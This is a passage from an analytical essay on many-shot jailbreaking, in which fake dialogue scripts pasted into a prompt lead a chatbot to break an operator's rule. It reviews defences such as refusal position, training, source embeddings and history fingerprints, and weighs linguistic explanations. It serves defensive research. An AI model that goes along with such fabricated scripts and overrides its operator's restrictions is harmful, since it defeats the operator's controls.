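(The paper gives 63.5 per cent as the undefended rate for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.)

One refusal at the end worked about as well here as the warnings had on Claude 2.0. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differ, but much of the gap between 54 and 2 per cent could come from position rather than from objections being especially effective.

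The position effect is also hard to reconcile with the belief model, which gives later examples less weight, so a refusal that comes last should have the least effect. Chen and colleagues propose instead that examples act like small steps of training. As they added examples of compliance, the language model's activations for a fixed harmful request drifted towards those for harmless requests, and they argue that the refusal pushes the activations back. But opposite pushes alone don't explain why position would matter. These language models also process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the question can't change the activations at the question itself, only what comes later, including the reply.

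When the refusal came at the end, lengthening the script from 32 to 256 examples did not make the attack more effective, and its success rate stayed at or below 4.2 per cent in four models. Because a single counter-example held up against 256 others, it behaves more like an objection than like one piece of evidence among many. The models could also just be copying the nearest pattern.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing a warning and a refusal of the same length, each placed either before or after the script. If the warning worked better in both positions, the form of the objection would matter. If both texts worked after the script but failed before it, the effect would come from position.

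### Training and the rate of learning

Anil and colleagues also tried to train the effect away. They measured it during ordinary chat training, both supervised learning (imitating good replies) and reinforcement learning (rewarding them). They then trained models specifically to respond well to scripts of up to ten examples, and tested the supervised version on scripts of up to 30. In every case, training made the bad behaviour less likely at the start of a script but left the rate of in-context learning, the exponent of the power law, essentially unchanged.

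Anil and colleagues wrote in announcing their results that training the model to refuse such scripts "merely delayed" the harmful replies. The trained model starts further from giving in, but each doubling of the script still brings it closer by the same proportion as before the training. Somebody who can keep adding examples will therefore eventually overcome the training. A delay can be enough if the model accepts only short inputs, but the longest inputs that models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more by early 2024.

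*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) shows that the rate can change. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary chats, and others were long scripts of bad behaviour followed by a proper reply. In half of the scripts, the dialogue sat inside a user's message and its speakers had invented labels instead of the model's real role tags.

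On scripts in which an assistant insults the user, the slope that measures learning went from −0.013 to 0.001 after training, which is practically flat. Two judge models rated only 3 and 4 per cent of the original model's replies appropriate after 48 examples, compared with 97 and 100 per cent of the trained model's. The trained model could still learn in general, as it did as well as the original on a puzzle it could solve only by studying examples. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests.

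On one set of harmful questions, the training made the slope shallower but did not flatten it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that a script of about 256 examples would start to work again, but the model can read only 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the length required. For those questions, the training may therefore have greatly increased the number of examples needed without preventing the attack. They credit their success to the invented labels, without which the training did not carry over to scripts unlike those in the training set.

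Even before training, replacing the real tags with invented labels flattened the slope on three of the four sets of scripts. This supports the footing explanation but conflicts with the 2024 finding that relabelling changed only the starting level. However, the researchers suspect the model was too small to fully follow the unfamiliar labels. If so, the script had less effect because the model couldn't process it properly, and it might have more effect on a larger model.

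### Marking the source inside the model

According to the footing explanation, the model would refuse again if it correctly identified the user as the writer of the scripted answers. Role tags already mark the source of the text, but Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on writing style, so a clearer label in the text may not be enough. Several research groups have therefore tried to encode the source of every token in the model's representation of it.

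A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second learned list that depends on where the token came from:

**x** = **e**(token) + **s**(source),

where the source is the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. The same word then starts out differently in a user's message and in the model's reply. Software assigns the source, so nobody can imitate it by writing in the right style. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token one embedding when it is part of an instruction and another when it is part of passive data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines source embeddings with special tokens to mark five levels of authority.

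Separating instructions from data can work very well against commands hidden in the data. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, cite an earlier system that reduced the success rate of one such attack from 96 per cent to zero.

The reader's script is harder to deal with because it arrives in the same message as the question, from the same person, so neither a source mark nor a role tag would separate the quoted lines from the request. Source marks also need levels that suit the problem. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) gives system and user instructions the same top level, so its marks would not rank the publisher's ban above the reader's requests.

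Ackerman and Panickssery tried and failed to counter long scripts with source marks, which add a "user" or "assistant" direction to the model's activations. They tested many variations, both during use and during training. The marks either left the scripts' effect unchanged or disrupted the model's normal processing along with it, and none reliably improved on training alone. In one variation, the model first learned to identify tokens with the assistant's mark perfectly, but this skill did not carry over to refusing at all.

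This counts against the simplest version of footing, in which a model that can tell whose words it is reading will stop continuing them. But the marks were artificial and the model was small, so a model trained with source embeddings from the start might use them better.

### Checking what happened

The remedy based on grounding is for the bot to confirm that the earlier exchange happened before relying on it. Asking the user helps little, because the user can simply say that it did. The application is a more reliable source because it can keep a record of the bot's replies, much like the mental diary of shared events that Clark describes.

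Giovanny and colleagues tested defences of this kind in 3,249 sessions with three families of models. One defence stores a digital fingerprint of the conversation and compares it with the history sent back on the next turn. It detected all 126 alterations for each model and raised no false alarms. But they also cite a study in which eight of 17 third-party chatbot plugins, on more than 10,000 websites, did not protect the history from alteration.

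A fingerprint would not expose the reader's script, because the stored history accurately records a message the reader sent. The application would have to search its log for the five answers and tell the bot that it had never given them. To test the role of common ground, the publisher could compare that note with one of equal length telling the bot that nobody had searched the log. Both notes would draw attention to the script, but only the first would remove the basis for believing in an agreement.

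### The cost of suspicion

Distrusting every message that contains a dialogue is the crudest remedy, and it would hinder legitimate uses, because people often paste real transcripts into chatbots. A customer may want to resume a conversation from another device or have one translated. Moderators need to check whether a chat broke the rules, and researchers study how chatbots behave. The publisher's own staff might paste in a conversation where the bot revealed an ending and ask what went wrong. A bot that refused to read it couldn't help them fix the problem.

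Giovanny and colleagues measured how much harm this kind of suspicion does. Established defences that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35 to 50 per cent of harmless sessions. A blunt refusal policy reduced the rate at which models adopted planted falsehoods to 2.4 per cent, but it ruined between 33 and 100 per cent of harmless turns. Defences that checked where text had come from kept that rate at or below 1.2 per cent, with no false alarms and no measured loss of usefulness. However, instructions without the usual telltale format got past these defences nearly half the time.

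False alarms at that rate matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 100 pasted transcripts is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but flags 35 per cent of the honest transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it would flag 3,565, and 3,465 of those would be honest.

Warnings can also discourage unnecessary refusals. *TRACE* (2026) includes a standing instruction to review the whole conversation for signs that it is heading somewhere harmful, but not to refuse just because a topic is sensitive. Anil and colleagues left the side effects of their own warnings for later work, so the fall to 2 per cent doesn't show how often those warnings would have worsened responses to legitimate requests.

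The single refusal at the end seems to have few side effects by comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised wrongful refusals from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent on one test and from 8.0 to 8.4 per cent on another, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. One of the training methods that Chen and colleagues compared it with raised wrongful refusals to 28 and 17 per cent on the same tests. But these tests consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they don't include requests to translate or moderate a transcript.

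The publisher could measure how much a remedy impairs the bot's legitimate work by giving it genuine transcripts, including some that reveal endings, and asking it to translate them, summarise them or flag the broken rule. None of these tasks requires the bot to reveal an ending that isn't already in the transcript. A good remedy would stop the bot from answering the reader's final question without making it worse at these tasks.

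## Whether the linguistic accounts explain the model or only describe it

Suppose the publisher tells its bot that the scripted exchange never took place, and the bot goes back to keeping endings secret, as the common-ground explanation predicts. A sceptic could still object that "the bot had assumed an agreement" only redescribes what happened, because the bot produces likely text and does not agree, presuppose things or stand by its words as people do. The sceptic could add that the only evidence for the assumption is the reply it is supposed to explain.

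### The case against treating models as speakers

The sceptic's argument starts from *speech acts*, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and asking. An act requires an intention, and on this view language models have none. A bookseller who tells a customer the wrong murderer in a mystery novel may have misremembered, or may have lied to avoid spoiling the ending. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer has malfunctioned, unless it has a goal of its own that the answer serves.

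Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out four objections to the claim that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may be unable to reason about other minds. Many theories of conversation require such reasoning. According to Paul Grice, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing it. Stalnaker's common ground also requires each party to track what the others accept. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) defends the objection about other minds by arguing that reasoning about minds requires learning causal relations, which models cannot do.

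The fourth objection, about norms, draws on an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that Williams and Bayne discuss. It holds that only something others can sanction can assert. Others must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting errors, which recalibrates itself after enough presses. It meets the first two conditions, but nothing is bad for a thermometer, so nobody can sanction it. They think current chatbots also fail the third condition. The objection applies especially to footing, because Goffman's principal is the party who has to stand by the words. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* concludes that either chatbots don't speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

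By this argument, the linguistic accounts' claim about the script, that "the bot accepted the agreement", is false if it means what it would mean for a person. If it means only that the bot replied as a person who had accepted the agreement would, it may be true, but it seems to add nothing to what was observed.

### What the objections leave open

Whether assertion requires intentions depends on the theory of assertion. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts these theories into four kinds, which define assertion by its norms, effects, causes or associated commitments. Only some of them need to mention what the speaker intends. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers calling a model's statements "quasi-assertions", but points out that the new name would not show that they convey information differently from human statements.

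Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that building Grice's intentions into the definition of linguistic competence excludes models before anyone has looked at what they do. That definition would also exclude a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". Williams and Bayne use toddlers to argue for a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly. They call such an answer *proto-assertion* and think chatbots are capable of it too.

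Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot has no mind. In one of their examples, ChatGPT told a writer that it had read essays it had never retrieved. People can call that statement false only because its words mean what they usually mean. This argument is about what the text means, and Stone and Stojnić stress that questions about language are separate from questions about systems. It therefore can't show that the bot responds to a presupposition as a listener would.

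Most of this debate is about whether models can speak, but the effect of the script depends on how a model reads. Leighton's distinction between norm-sensitivity and norm-responsibility is more useful here. A norm-sensitive system follows and adjusts to norms through learned patterns, and a norm-responsible one also recognises them as binding on itself. Leighton thinks models are only norm-sensitive. If a user corrects a model that has called Sydney the capital of Australia, the model typically apologises and says Canberra, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Likewise, the publisher's bot may owe the reader nothing, as the commitment-based version of common ground implies, and still reply as if it had an obligation. The sceptic's remaining objection is that this "as if" explains nothing.

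### Learned regularities and levels of explanation

A defender of the linguistic accounts can answer that models learn from human dialogue, which follows these regularities. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2026) describes a view on which the norms of correct use leave traces in training data that models can learn. If so, the claim that "the bot replies as a person would" adds something, because it lets researchers use what they know about people to predict replies they haven't yet observed.

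However, a model that could learn a regularity has not necessarily learned it. The training data also contains plays, novels and published transcripts, whose readers are not parties to the dialogue. And models have often failed to check common ground where people would, so researchers have to test separately for each human habit.

The defender can also say that the linguistic theories and the statistics explain the model at different levels. When a pocket calculator shows 12 after someone enters 7 + 5, arithmetic and the wiring both explain the display, and the two explanations don't compete. Similarly, a linguistic theory specifies what a listener infers, and a Bayesian model specifies how confidence in that inference changes. A researcher using the Bayesian model still has to choose which hypothesis the examples are evidence for, and the linguistic accounts distinguish the possible ones.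 For the publisher's bot, the hypothesis could be that endings are allowed here, that the bot gave the earlier answers itself, or that the reader wants it to play a part.

A higher-level explanation of the model has to do what arithmetic does for the calculator. Arithmetic predicts the display for sums nobody has tried, and a wrong answer would reveal a fault. A linguistic account that fitted every possible result could neither predict new results nor reveal faults. In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick instead use common ground and the conversational score as standards that a good conversational system should meet. One of their requirements is that a model keep the common ground of different conversations separate. They doubt that current models can do this reliably, because a model handles its context as one long string of tokens.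 By their standard, the bot makes a mistake when it relies on the script, but the standard doesn't explain why the bot does so.

### The Rational Speech Act framework

One proposed bridge between the levels is the *Rational Speech Act framework*, which puts reasoning about what speakers mean into the language of probability. It begins with a literal listener, who takes an utterance *u* at face value and rules out every state of the world *s* in which it would be false:

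*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) · ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

P(*s*) is the probability of the state beforehand, and ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means that the values are then scaled to add up to one. A speaker who knows the state prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it:

*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ *L*₀(*s* | *u*)

(Fuller versions also count the effort of producing the utterance.) Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the utterance to the states in which such a speaker would have chosen it:

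*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) · *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

The last line is Bayes' theorem, which the belief model also uses. The linguistic theory supplies *S*₁, which determines how strongly each utterance counts as evidence.

Suppose the publisher has one of three rules: the bot may reveal no endings, only those of older novels, or all of them. A new employee considers the rules equally likely and hears the bot say, "I can tell you how the older novels end." The bot could instead have said that it can't reveal any endings, or that it can reveal them all.

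Taken literally, the reply is true under two of the rules, so each gets a probability of ½. If only older endings are allowed, the reply is the only true one available, so the speaker chooses it with probability 1. If all endings are allowed, the broader reply is also true and more informative. The literal listener would assign the correct rule a probability of 1 after the broader reply and ½ after the narrower one, so the speaker chooses the narrower one with probability ½ / (½ + 1) = ⅓. The pragmatic listener therefore weighs the two rules 1 to ⅓, which gives a probability of ¾ that only older endings are allowed and ¼ that all endings are.

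| House rule | Before the reply | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener | Listener who knows a reader invented the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No endings | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Older novels only | 33% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| All endings | 33% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

The employee concludes that the new mystery's ending is probably secret, although the bot did not mention new novels. The last column shows that an invented reply is equally likely under all three rules, so it gives the employee no evidence for one rule over another.

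A listener may not know whether a script is genuine. If the chance that it is genuine is *w*, then *n* replies of this kind have the probability

P(*n* replies | *s*) = *w* · *S*₁(*u* | *s*)ⁿ + (1 − *w*) · *q*ⁿ,

where *q* is the chance that somebody inventing a script would write each one. Now let the listener be the publisher's bot, 98 per cent sure that it may tell no endings, with the rest divided equally between the other two rules. Let *w* be 10 per cent. If an inventor would certainly write such replies (*q* = 1), the bot's confidence in the ban falls only to 97.9 per cent, however many there are. If *q* is one half, it falls to 95 per cent after five replies and 46 per cent after ten, because such a consistent run begins to look too unlikely to be invented.

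The same equations can therefore predict that a script will have almost no effect or that its effect will grow with its length. A linguistic account could accommodate the findings on long scripts in this way, but a growing effect would be poor evidence for the framework unless researchers had a separate way to measure *w* and *q*.

### Whether the framework suits models

Gvoždiak argues that researchers should prefer the Rational Speech Act framework to human-centred theories such as Grice's, which assume rational people who cooperate and aim at truth. Models are trained to produce probable words, so testing them against those assumptions introduces a bias. Gvoždiak cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues in which models did better when the right answer was more probable text, even on tasks with only one correct answer. The framework uses degrees instead of sharp categories and makes numerical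 predictions, which Gvoždiak considers a better match for neural networks. Gvoždiak also thinks that people and models can never reach the shared context that Stalnaker describes, because what they can presuppose differs too much.

The case for moving away from human-centred theories is strong, but this framework remains more human-centred than the argument suggests. Its literal listener is defined by truth, and its speaker is an idealised cooperative person. Gvoždiak acknowledges that the framework assumes communication is cooperative and rational. The theory and the network both use probabilities, but this does not show that the network follows the theory's steps.

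*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' judgements fit the framework, using examples of *Moore's paradox* such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting the first implies believing it. Like people, the 12 models generally judged these sentences to be less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions.

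The researchers then described 12 situations and asked each model how likely a speaker in each one was to say the sentence. Separately, they asked how likely each situation was, given that the speaker had said the sentence. A listener who reasons about speakers should accept only the situations in which a speaker would say it. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted 27 to 58 per cent of the situations in which they had ruled out a speaker saying it, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2 to 34 per cent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces, which suggests that they recalled the paradox instead of working it out.

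These results support the claim that models learn regularities from human language, but they count against this framework as the explanation. The mismatch is in the models' answers, so the problem goes beyond not knowing their internal steps. However, Moore's paradox is famous, so the models may have recalled a textbook answer. With a publisher's house rule, which has no such answer to recall, a model might rely more on reasoning about the speaker, or do worse.

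### Differences that counting examples would miss

A linguistic account does more than rename the result if it predicts a difference that counting examples does not. Take two scripts that reveal the same number of endings, *N*, but present them differently. In the belief model's terms,

log odds of revealing the new ending = *b* + *g* · *N*^(1−*a*) + *δ*,

where *δ* is the effect of the presentation. Counting alone predicts that *δ* is zero. A linguistic account should predict whether it is positive or negative before anyone runs the test, because a Bayesian account can often absorb a result afterwards, as it can with the warnings that made long scripts fail.

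**Quoted or unquoted dialogue.** Footing predicts a negative *δ* when the message clearly presents the dialogue as a quotation. Zheng and colleagues provide the closest evidence. In one version of their test, a pupil read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as a comment. This raised the rate at which models called the sentence sensible by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The same classroom setting raised the rate for an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So models can distinguish reading words aloud from asserting them, at least when asked whether the speaker makes sense, but a request for an ending doesn't ask them to consider that.

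**Stated or implied permission.** The reader could end the same script by stating that the bot may reveal endings, or by asking a question that assumes it may. Neither version adds an example. The presupposition explanation predicts that the question will work better, because a statement invites the objection that the reader has no authority to give permission. If the statement worked just as well, the explanation would lose much of its support.

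**Limited or general permission.** Suppose the scripted bot reveals the endings of five older novels after saying either "I can tell you how the older novels end" or "I can tell you how the novels end." The number of examples is the same, but the first remark implies that newer endings are secret. A pragmatic listener who takes the script as genuine should therefore be less willing to reveal the new mystery's ending after the first remark than after the second. Researchers could also ask about an older novel that the script leaves out. General caution would make the model less willing to reveal either ending, whereas the implied limit should make it less willing to reveal only the new one.
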